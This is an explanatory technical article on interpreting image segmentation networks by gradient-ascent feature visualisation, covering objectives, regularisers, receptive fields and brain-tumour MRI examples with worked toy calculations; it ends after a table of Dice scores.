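# Feature visualisation by gradient ascent for segmentation networks: what synthetic inputs show and what they guarantee

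## What does gradient ascent on the input of a segmentation network do?

Feature visualisation by gradient ascent is a method for studying a trained neural network. It starts from an image, often random noise, and changes the pixels in small steps to make a chosen part of the network respond more strongly. This search is called activation maximisation. The result is a synthetic input, which people read as a picture of what that part of the network is sensitive to.

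Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A segmentation network labels every pixel (or every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent, in a scan made of slices), so its output is a map. Self-driving cars use such maps to find the road. Radiologists and surgeons need to know where a structure ends as well as whether it is there, as Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in their survey of explanation methods for these networks, *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*.

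### From pixels to labels

The network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale scan and three for a colour photograph. It outputs another grid, which holds a raw score, called a logit, for each class at each pixel. The softmax function converts the logits at a pixel into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label. For a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels and two classes, tumour and background, the network outputs 524,288 logits.

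Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel with a tumour logit of 2 and a background logit of 0 gets a tumour probability of 0.88, and so does a pixel with logits of 5 and 3. A class can therefore become more probable just because the other logits fall. For this reason, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) maximises the logit instead of the probability in its experiments on classifiers.

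The standard example of a segmentation network is U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox published in 2015 for biomedical images. Its first half, the encoder, is a stack of convolutions, which are small filters that slide over the image and each produce a grid of responses called a channel. Every few convolutions, the encoder halves the resolution, so an image 256 pixels wide shrinks to 128, 64, 32 and finally 16 cells across. Each of those final cells draws on a large patch of the image, which helps the network identify what is there but makes it harder to locate edges exactly. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to full size in steps. Skip connections copy the encoder's channels to the decoder at each matching resolution, which restores the fine detail lost in shrinking. A last layer turns the channels at each pixel into logits.

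In this layout, the logit at one pixel depends on a wide neighbourhood of the input, both through the deep route via the coarse grids and through the short routes via the skip connections. Any change that gradient ascent makes to the image therefore mixes contributions from both kinds of route.

Two scores measure how well a predicted region matches the true one. With $P$ for the set of predicted pixels and $T$ for the true set,

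$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}.$$

Suppose a radiologist marks 10 pixels as tumour, the network marks 8, and 6 of them coincide. Dice is 12/18, or 0.67, and IoU (intersection over union) is 6/12, or 0.5. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions, but they differ for partial overlap, so a Dice score from one paper and an IoU from another need converting to the same measure before they are compared. Both count only pixels, so a network that breaks one bus into three pieces can still score well if the pieces cover most of the bus. Neither score shows which features of the image led the network to the right pixels, which is what explanation methods try to find out.

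### Climbing the gradient

Pick a single number that the network computes from an image $x$, for instance the tumour logit at one pixel, and call it $a$. This number is the objective. (A segmentation network offers a whole map of logits, so somebody has to decide which of them to combine, and how.) The gradient of $a$ with respect to the input is itself a grid the size of the image. At each input pixel it gives the rate at which $a$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of neural networks, computes the whole grid in one backward pass. Gradient ascent then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and repeats:

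$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which stay frozen. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method on classifiers, describes the usual practice. The search starts from a random image, uses a step size found by trial and error, and stops once the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps every time.

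As an example, a toy network takes as input a strip of three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Its tumour logit for the middle pixel is twice that pixel's brightness, minus the brightness of each neighbour, so the gradient is (−1, 2, −1). Gradient ascent starts from a uniform grey strip, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the logit is 0. One step of size 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) and a logit of 0.6. A second gives (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) and a logit of 1.2. The strip now has a bright spot on a dark background, which correctly shows what this network scores as tumour. The neighbours darkened even though the objective was only the middle pixel's logit, because a segmentation network's logit for one pixel also depends on the pixels around it.

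The toy example is linear, so its gradient is constant and the logit would increase without limit if the pixels were not kept between 0 and 1. In a real network, the gradient differs from one image to the next, so the procedure has to recompute it at every step. Gradient ascent is also not guaranteed to find the highest possible logit. At best it reaches a local maximum, and which one can depend on the starting image.

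Training a segmentation network keeps the images fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights, reducing an error measured against outlines that people have drawn. Activation maximisation computes gradients in the same way, but it changes the image while the weights stay fixed, and it uses no outlines. A trained network can be tested on images it has not seen, and a poor Dice score exposes a bad one. There is no comparable test for a synthetic input because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

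Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons to synthesise an image rather than search a dataset for the real images that produce the strongest response. The most persuasive is that real images can be ambiguous. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible, and the dataset may not contain an image that would. Gradient ascent adds only what raises the objective. Zhu and Cangelosi make the same point in causal terms, arguing that optimisation separates what causes the response from what merely tends to accompany it.

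Gradient ascent isolates a cause of the network's output, but a person may not be able to recognise that cause. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, unconstrained ascent on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, produces high-frequency noise. CaffeNet labels the noise "bell pepper", though nobody could see a pepper in it. Starting from a real photograph can produce an adversarial example, such as a school bus changed so slightly that it still looks like a school bus, but which the classifier labels "ostrich". Practitioners therefore usually add a regulariser, a penalty or random transformation that steers the ascent towards smoother or more natural images.

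### One image or the whole model

Most explanations of segmentation networks take the form of an attribution map, a heat map laid over one particular image to show which of its pixels influenced the output. The simplest kind uses exactly the gradient described above. Gipiškis and colleagues write it as

$$G_A(x,c) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \sum_{(i,j)\in A} g_c(x_{ij}),$$

where $g_c(x_{ij})$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$ and $A$ is the set of pixels of interest. The sum is there for convenience: a separate map for every output pixel would leave the reader with thousands of maps for one class in one image. Add a small multiple of $G_A$ to the image and you have taken the first step of gradient ascent on the summed logits. An attribution map stops before that step and displays the gradient. Activation maximisation takes the step, and then several hundred more.

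Attribution methods explain a network's output on a particular image, while synthetic inputs give more direct evidence about how the model behaves in general. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method for classifiers, to segmentation. Their version builds its heat map from a weighted sum of the network's internal channels. Applied to a U-Net trained on street scenes, it revealed that the network detected the sky in one photograph mainly because of the trees next to it. If gradient ascent on the sky logits, starting from noise, kept producing something like treetops, that would suggest the network relies on trees to detect sky in other images too.

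Gipiškis and colleagues classify activation maximisation as a "global" explanation, one that depends on the network's weights and not on any particular input. The label fits best when the ascent starts from noise. When it starts from a photograph, the result keeps much of that photograph, so it falls somewhere between a global explanation and one specific to that input.

### From 2009 to the first segmentation networks

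Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. They had to try stimuli one at a time, whereas in an artificial network the gradient gives the direction in which to change the stimulus next.

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, first applying it to restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network that learns without labels. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied it to convolutional classifiers, generating images that maximise the score of a chosen class. Their paper also introduced the plain gradient heat map. Google's DeepDream made activation maximisation famous in 2015 by maximising all the units of a layer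 at once, which produced images that many people found psychedelic. In 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert produced far more legible images from the different layers of the classifier GoogLeNet, largely by using better regularisers.

Researchers were late to apply gradient ascent on the input to segmentation networks. In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, Couteaux, Nempont, Pizaine and colleagues (2019) ran it on a network that outlines liver tumours in CT images, and plotted how features of the image changed during the ascent. Other researchers tried the method on brain-tumour networks at about the same time.

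It has stayed rare since. The tables in the 2024 survey list 48 works on explaining segmentation networks, and the liver study is the only one that the survey describes as inspired by DeepDream. The survey leaves out the work on brain tumours, so there are more such studies, but probably not many more. The survey sorts the field into five families: methods built on prototypes, on counterfactual images, on perturbing the input or the network's activations, on gradients, and on changes to the architecture. Activation maximisation appears only in the survey's account of how explanation methods for classifiers developed, and not in any of the five families. Gipiškis's doctoral dissertation, *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (2025), keeps the same families and observes that most of the techniques explain one image at a time. Low demand may partly explain this, since a radiologist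 usually has a question about a particular scan, and a picture of what the network responds to in general does not answer it.

Gipiškis also reports that no study had yet examined how explanation methods fail on segmentation networks in particular; the published criticism concerned classifiers. Much of the evidence about how far to trust a synthetic input from a tumour network therefore has to come from networks that label whole photographs.

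### Four meanings of "robustness"

Discussions of these images use "robustness" and its relatives for four different properties.

- Robustness to a feature means that the network's output does not depend on that feature, which makes it the opposite of sensitivity. A liver network that draws the same outline whether a tumour's texture is smooth or mottled is robust to texture.
- Adversarial robustness means that the output stays correct under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. A network has it if an attacker's noise, too faint for a radiologist to see, leaves the tumour outline where it was.
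- Stability means that repeated runs with other seeds, starting images or settings give the same reading. Ten ascents from ten different noise images that all end in round, bright blobs are stable.
- Faithfulness means that what the synthetic input suggests is true of how the network treats real images. The blobs are faithful if round, bright lesions in real scans raise the tumour logits more than ragged, dark ones do.

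Couteaux and colleagues use "robustness" in the first sense, in which it is not always a merit. Robustness to the brand of scanner is desirable, but robustness to a feature that radiologists rely on may be a defect. Robustness to texture also doesn't protect a network against an attacker, who can alter the image in ways that correspond to no named feature.

Stability is also easy to confuse with faithfulness, because runs can agree with one another and still miss some of what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues report that on classifiers, ascents from different random images often converge to similar results. They treat this as a problem, because a single neuron can respond to several quite different things. One unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, so ten runs that all produced a human face would miss the lions.

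## What is maximised when the output is a whole map?

For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the user picks one of 1,000 scores to increase. For a segmentation network, the user must also choose which pixels to include and how to combine their scores, and different choices can produce very different images from the same network.

The table lists four choices. Here $g_c(x_{ij})$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$, $p_c(x_{ij})$ is that class's softmax probability at the same pixel, $y_{ij}$ is the class that a target mask assigns to the pixel, and $h_k(x)_{uv}$ is the response of internal channel $k$ at cell $(u,v)$ of its grid.

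| Objective | Number to increase | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | $g_c(x_{ij})$ | Which surroundings make the network label this pixel as class $c$? |
| Region $A$ | $\sum_{(i,j)\in A} g_c(x_{ij})$ | What raises the score of class $c$ throughout this region? |
| Target mask $y$ | $\sum_{i,j} \log p_{y_{ij}}(x_{ij})$ | Which image would the network label like this mask? |
| Internal channel $k$ | $\sum_{u,v} h_k(x)_{uv}$ | Which pattern does this part of the network respond to? |

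### One pixel

A single pixel's logit is the closest equivalent to a classifier's class score. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, the choice of pixel matters little away from the image border, and one synthetic input can represent many positions.

The pixel's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it, limits what such an image can show. Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, distinguish the theoretical field, the largest area that could influence the pixel, from the effective field, the area that actually does. A filter three cells wide extends the theoretical field by one cell on each side. Each time the encoder halves the resolution, a cell spans twice as many input pixels in each direction, so deeper networks have much wider fields. Loos and colleagues built ten U-Nets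 with theoretical fields from 54 to 570 pixels across, all with about 31 million parameters.

The gradient of one pixel's logit is exactly zero outside that pixel's theoretical receptive field. If the field is 100 pixels across and the input is a 512 by 512 CT slice, ascent on that logit can change at most 10,000 of the 262,144 input pixels, less than 4%, and the rest keep their starting values. A tumour wider than 100 pixels can't appear whole in the result, but nothing outside the field affects that pixel's label either. By contrast, Vinogradova and colleagues point out that their heat map for a single pixel can extend beyond its receptive field, because the pixel only determines each channel's weight, and the map then shows those channels across the whole image.

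*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one, and that influence within the theoretical field approaches a Gaussian, highest in the middle. In the medical image reconstruction networks in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), the theoretical field at the shallowest depth is 49 by 49 pixels, but far fewer pixels have a meaningful influence.

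Loos and colleagues measure the effective receptive field with the derivative of the central output pixel with respect to each input pixel. Gradient ascent follows the same derivative, so its changes to the input will tend to be strongest near the target pixel and fade outwards, whatever the class. A round blob in the middle of a synthetic input may therefore reflect this pattern as much as the shape of tumours.

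How much useful context a small receptive field excludes depends on the task. Loos and colleagues found that U-Nets reached their best performance with small receptive fields when contrast alone was enough to find the object, but needed larger ones for more complex tasks.

### A region

The summed logits behind the heat maps in the previous section can also be maximised by gradient ascent. Vinogradova and colleagues sum them over a region, which can be a single pixel, one object or the entire image. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* (Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi, 2019) uses the mean instead for its heat maps. Maximising the mean rather than the sum only rescales the gradient, but if the objective also contains a penalty, this changes the penalty's relative weight.

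The user should fix the region before the ascent begins. Some attribution methods in the survey by Gipiškis and colleagues sum only over pixels that the network already assigns to the class:

$$L^c(x) = \sum_{i,j} [\hat{c}_{ij} = c]\; g_c(x_{ij}),$$

where $\hat{c}_{ij}$ is the predicted class and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This makes sense for explaining a tumour outline that the network has drawn. For ascent from noise it can fail at the first step: if the network labels no pixel of the noise as tumour, the sum is empty and its gradient is zero.

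A fixed region has a different problem, which the toy network from the previous section makes visible. Its tumour logit at pixel $i$ of a strip is

$$o_i = -x_{i-1} + 2x_i - x_{i+1},$$

which is a filter with weights (−1, 2, −1). Maximising the logit at one pixel leads to the bright spot seen there, 0, 1, 0, with a score of 2.

If the objective is the sum of the logits over a long strip, each interior pixel contributes to three of them, with weight 2 in its own logit and −1 in each neighbour's. These weights add to 0, so the gradient is zero at every interior pixel. A blank interior and a striped one give the same total, and gradient ascent changes only the pixels at the ends of the strip.

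Most networks pass filter responses through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the responses are summed after the ReLU, negative ones no longer cancel positive ones. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 has responses 2, −2, 2, −2, which become 2, 0, 2, 0, an average of 1 per pixel. Repeating 1, 0, 0 averages only 2/3, and no pattern does better than alternating pixels. On a dark strip of 100 pixels, alternating stripes score 100, while a single bright pixel scores 2. A solid bar of any length from two pixels to the full strip also scores 2, because its two end pixels have responses of 1 each and the responses between them are zero.

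Ascent on this objective will even break up an existing object. A bar of five bright pixels on a dark background, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, has a score of 2. The second and fourth pixels lower the responses of the two ends, so their gradient is negative and they darken. As they do, the response of the middle pixel rises above zero, which makes their gradient more negative. The ascent ends with three separate objects, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and a score of 6.

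Maximising an objective over an area therefore tends to produce repeated texture, whatever a single object looks like. A real U-Net uses far more context than a three-pixel filter, and its later layers could in principle classify a field of stripes as background. But its training scans probably contained no region packed edge to edge with small lesions, so training would have done little to teach it this.

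Repetition also appears in classifiers, which have no map to sum over. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output that contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one pepper. They suggest that the network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or that it may have learned the whole shape but pixel-by-pixel ascent can add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a pepper. Summing over a region makes the second explanation more plausible, since every additional patch adds to the total. Repeated tumour texture is therefore weak evidence that a segmentation network does not use tumour shape.

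### A target mask

A mask fixes the label of every pixel, including those that should not be tumour. The ascent then looks for an image that the network would label in the same way, by minimising the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_{y_{ij}}(x_{ij}),$$

the usual training error for segmentation networks. (Minimising it is the same as increasing the sum of log-probabilities in the table.) Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, applied it to four fully convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs with 21 classes, taking the masks from real photographs.

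A sum of logits gives every pixel in the region equal weight throughout the ascent, even after the network has labelled it correctly with near certainty. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has a magnitude of one minus that class's probability. A pixel therefore has a weight of 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, and 0.90 when it is 0.10, so the ascent concentrates on pixels that the network still mislabels.

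The toy network shows the difference. Give it a background logit of 0 everywhere and ask for tumour on the middle three pixels of a five-pixel strip, with darkness beyond both ends:

| Image | Tumour logits | Sum after ReLU (higher is better) | Cross-entropy with the mask (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 1, −1 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1, 2, −2, 2, −1 | 4 | 3.01 |

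The stripes score higher than the solid bar under the region objective but lower under the mask objective. They lose under the mask because the network confidently labels their dark middle pixel as background, where the mask requires tumour.

A mask only partly prevents repetition, however. It specifies each pixel's class but not the number of objects, so several small cars packed into a car-shaped region can match it as well as one large car. Sandoval-Segura's images did contain repeated car parts where the cars should have been.

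A variant restricts the ascent to part of an image. Sandoval-Segura blanked out a square of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x', y) + \lambda \,\lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_2,$$

where $x$ is the photograph with the blanked square, $x'$ is the image under construction, $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalises changes outside the square. This narrows the question to what would fill the gap, given the surroundings and the labels. With the surroundings held nearly fixed, a plausible filling is also easier to recognise than a whole image made from nothing.

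### An internal channel

The objectives so far all use the network's output, but a user can also maximise responses inside the network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which presents images from the classifier GoogLeNet, lists objectives for a channel at one position, a channel across all positions, and a whole layer. For a whole layer, the objective is the sum of squared responses, as in DeepDream. Most images in the article come from maximising a channel across all positions.

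These options and their problems carry over to segmentation networks unchanged, because internal channels are grids in both kinds of network. A channel's value at one position depends only on its receptive field, which is small in the early layers, and a sum over all positions increases when a pattern repeats across the image.

Natekar and colleagues maximised internal filters in three networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They write the objective as

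$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \Phi_{k,l}(x) - R_\theta(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2 \right),$$

where $\Phi_{k,l}$ is the activation of filter $k$ in layer $l$ and the other two terms are penalties. The networks take four channels as input, so each synthetic input is a set of four grey-scale pictures. Without the penalties, the result was random, repeating patterns with high-frequency noise. That fits the stripes in the toy example, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because pooling and strided convolutions, the operations that shrink the grid, also put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, as *Feature Visualization* shows.

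A channel objective shows what a channel responds to, but not how the rest of the network uses that response. Through later layers, a strong response may raise the tumour score, lower it, or do either depending on other channels. Tumour-like blobs in a channel's synthetic input therefore do not show that the network would label them as tumour. Users can check this by running the image through the whole network and looking at the predicted map. They can also combine several channels into one objective to aim for a concept.

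### Logits or probabilities

Any of the output objectives can use logits or probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits for their classifier, since a class can become more probable just because other classes' scores fall. They also tried probabilities, but the images were less visually prominent.

If a pixel has a tumour logit of 1 and a liver logit of 3, raising the tumour logit to 5 lifts the tumour probability from 0.12 to 0.88, and so does lowering the liver logit to −1. An image made in the second way might lack liver and show nothing that resembles a tumour.

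*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits but suggests another possible reason, that softmax is hard to optimise through. For two classes, the gradient of the tumour probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla (g_{\text{tumour}} - g_{\text{background}}).$$

If the starting image has a tumour probability of 0.001, the factor in front is about 0.001 and the ascent barely moves. Taking the logarithm removes the small $p$ from the factor and leaves $1-p$, so it should fix the problem if slow progress is the only cause. Olah and his co-authors report that, in their experience, an equivalent trick worked no better than maximising raw probabilities. This favours the original explanation, but they give no measurements.

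Logits have drawbacks too, because maximising one class's logit can raise a similar class's logit even more. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximises a classifier's "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. To show what is distinctive about a class, they recommend maximising its softmax probability or the logarithm of that probability. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found a similar effect in heat maps for a photograph whose three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps computed from logits looked very similar, while those computed from probabilities differed.

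Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. If the same function of the image, $s(x)$, is added to every logit of a classifier, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla s(x)$. Two classifiers that behave identically can therefore have completely different logit gradients, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooled grid. The alteration changed heat maps computed from logits but not those computed from probabilities.

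The argument also applies to segmentation networks, where the added function could even differ from pixel to pixel because softmax acts at each pixel separately. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as strange as the altered classifier, but it does not directly prevent it, since the training error depends only on probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients in ordinary classifiers look meaningful because the logits implicitly model what images of each class look like. If so, ascent on a logit would find a typical image according to that implicit model, which may reveal little about how the network tells classes apart.

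For a network with two classes, a simple solution is to maximise the difference between the tumour logit and the background logit. Adding the same function to both logits leaves the difference unchanged, and its gradient has no factor that shrinks towards zero. The ascent can still suppress background, but with only two classes that has the same effect on the label as adding evidence for tumour. With 21 classes the choice of objective is less clear. Maximising the car logit may bring in features that cars share with buses, while maximising the car log-probability may produce an image that is mainly unlike a bus. Running the ascent with each objective, and checking which class scores highest at each pixel, gives more information than using either alone.

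### Where the ascent starts

The starting image can make a large difference, as the toy network with a ReLU shows. If the ascent starts from the repeated pattern 1, 0, 0, it stays there, because brightening either dark pixel between two bright ones would at first lower the total. That pattern scores 2/3 per pixel, whereas alternating stripes would score 1. A uniform grey strip with darkness beyond its ends does develop stripes, but slowly. Its interior responses are all zero, and standard software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so the first step changes only the two pixels at each end. Stripes then spread inwards, much as they did in the five-pixel bar.

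Gradient ascent usually starts from random noise, which gives it variation to work on across the whole image. Natekar and colleagues used noise when visualising the filters in their brain-tumour network. With noise, the user doesn't have to choose any particular content to start from, but any part of it that the objective doesn't affect remains in the final image.

An average image is a smoother starting point. Simonyan and colleagues trained their classifier on images with the training mean subtracted, so starting from all zeros and adding the mean to the result amounted to starting from the mean image. Nguyen and colleagues list starting from an average of real training images as one way to get a more coherent image overall, and starting from averages of separate groups of images as a way to show the different things one neuron responds to. Sandoval-Segura started from a flat colour, the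 average of each colour channel in the original photograph. A flat start is less of a problem with a target mask than in the toy example, because the mask requires different labels in different places.

When the ascent starts from a real scan, the result shows how that scan would have to change for the network to predict a tumour there, rather than which features the network associates with tumour in general. A radiologist can read this result more easily because the anatomy around the region is real. But the ascent may also produce an adversarial example, in which the predicted map shows a tumour and the scan still looks healthy.

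## How is the image kept readable, and how much comes from the constraints?

Plain gradient ascent tends to produce harsh dots and stripes, whichever objective the user picks. Regularisers make the result readable by ruling out some images and favouring others, so part of what a reader sees may come from the regulariser and not from the network.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without regularisers, Natekar and colleagues got extreme pixel values and repeating patterns from their brain-tumour networks. As in the toy network, a filter's response grows with contrast, so gradient ascent can keep increasing the response by making bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker. Black and white limit the pixel values in a photograph, but MRI intensities have no fixed scale, so the user has to choose a limit.

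The fine patterns come partly from the layers that reduce the resolution. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with weights 1, 1, 1, moves along a strip two pixels at a time, centred on pixels 2, 4, 6 and so on. Pixel 4 contributes only to the response centred on it, while pixel 5 contributes to the responses centred on 4 and 6. The gradient of the summed responses is therefore 1, 2, 1, 2 along the strip, although the filter does not detect stripes. In two dimensions the values are 1, 2 and 4, arranged in a grid, and the ascent adds this grid to the image at every step. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect because it passes the gradient to one cell per block and gives the others zero. A U-Net that halves its resolution four times has four such layers, each with a coarser grid than the last.

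These operations are probably not the whole cause. *Feature Visualization* calls them an important part of the explanation but says that its authors do not fully understand the patterns. It also reports that running the optimisation for long enough usually shows some of what the neuron detects, under the noise. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, and they appear less often in classifiers trained to resist such examples.

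The problem has grown with newer classifiers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten synthetic inputs for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These inputs had far more of their energy in fine detail than real photographs do, even though the method already favoured coarse structure. Inputs made with older classifiers such as VGG did not show this excess.

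### Penalties on pixels

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the objective. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, follow both gradients at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_a \nabla a(x_t) - \eta_R \nabla R(x_t),$$

where $a$ is the activation and the two step sizes set the balance between response and penalty. They used 0.1 for both on a VGG-16 classifier of small photographs.

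An L2 penalty subtracts $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by $\lambda$, from the objective. Its gradient at each pixel is proportional to the pixel's value, so each step pulls every pixel towards zero, and pulls the most extreme ones hardest. For the toy filter (−1, 2, −1) from the previous sections, the best three-pixel strip under this penalty is the filter divided by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and with $\lambda = 10$ it gives the same pattern at a tenth of the contrast. The penalty limits extreme values, but in a linear network it does not remove stripes. In a real network, changing the contrast can alter which units are active, so the pattern may change somewhat too.

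Total variation charges for differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| \right).$$

Isolated dots and narrow stripes incur a large penalty because brightness rises and falls repeatedly, while a single edge incurs a small one. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether the change takes one pixel or ten, so blurring the edge doesn't reduce the penalty. If the differences were squared, the sudden edge would add 1 and the ten-step ramp only 0.1, which would push the image towards the ramp.

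But total variation can remove noise without restoring the right object. In the toy network with a ReLU, the strip 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 scored 4 and the solid bar 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 scored 2. Their total variations are also 4 and 2. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the stripes still score higher, 2 against 1. At a weight of 1 both score zero, and above that a blank strip scores higher than either. No weight makes the solid bar score highest, because the penalty measures only roughness, not whether the network needs it.

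Another way to suppress fine detail is to blur the image slightly before each step. *Feature Visualization* shows that this amounts to an L2 penalty on each frequency, with a larger penalty on finer detail, and that it discourages genuine edges along with noise. This drawback matters more for segmentation than for classification, because a network that has to outline a tumour may well have filters that respond to sharp boundaries, and a blurred synthetic input would show them badly.

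### Random shifts and rotations

Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each gradient calculation. In the example above, the gradient 1, 2, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1 when the image moves by one pixel. Over many steps with odd and even shifts, each pixel receives an average of 1.5, so the stripes cancel. A broad shape survives because it still overlaps with itself after a small shift.

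Formally, the ascent now maximises the average response over a set of transformations $\tau$,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a(\tau(x)) \right],$$

which excludes any pattern that works only in exact alignment with the network's grid. Rotation does the same less evenly. Turning a slice 240 pixels wide by 10 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 21 pixels, but moves one that lies 10 pixels from the centre by less than 2. Fine detail therefore has a better chance of surviving in the middle of the image, which a reader could mistake for a preference of the network.

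For GoogLeNet, a classifier, *Feature Visualization* combined two rounds of jitter, of up to 16 and up to 8 pixels, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%. These transformations are easy to apply when the objective is a class score or an internal channel summed over all positions, because it does not specify a location, but segmentation objectives often do. If the target is a mask, the user has to transform the mask along with the image. Otherwise the image is optimised to match the same mask from many positions at once, which would smear the object's boundary.

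### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of brightness to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Instead of changing pixels, the ascent can change the waves and move the broad ones faster. The image is then

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

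where $z$ holds the numbers that the ascent adjusts, $w$ holds a fixed weight for each frequency and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels.

The weight scales both the gradient that reaches $z$ and the effect of $z$ on the image, so under plain gradient ascent a wave with a tenth of the weight grows a hundred times more slowly. Fine waves can still dominate the image, but only if the gradient consistently reinforces them over many steps.

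This change does not move the maxima of the objective, but it affects the path of the ascent and so which local maximum it reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. However, with all other regularisers switched off, the change still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

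The same article also removes the correlation between colours, which it measures on the training photographs. A brain-tumour network would need its own version of this step, since its channels are different kinds of MRI scan rather than red, green and blue.

All these methods rely on simple assumptions about images. A stronger approach trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among its outputs. This produces the most photorealistic results, but a convincing tumour could then come from what the generator has learned about tumours as easily as from what the segmentation network has learned.

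### Three brain-tumour networks

Natekar and colleagues give the fullest account of regularisers on segmentation networks. They trained three networks on BraTS 2018, a public collection of MRI scans of brain tumours called gliomas. DenseUnet and ResUnet are U-Nets whose encoders come from the classifiers DenseNet-121 and ResNet. SimUnet resembles ResUnet but lacks its skip connections and its residual connections, which are shortcuts within the encoder and decoder. All three work on two-dimensional slices, because three-dimensional results would have been harder to display and analyse.

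On 48 scans held back from training, the networks had these Dice scores:

| Region | SimUnet | ResUnet | DenseUnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.830 |
| Tumour core | 0.693 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.685 |

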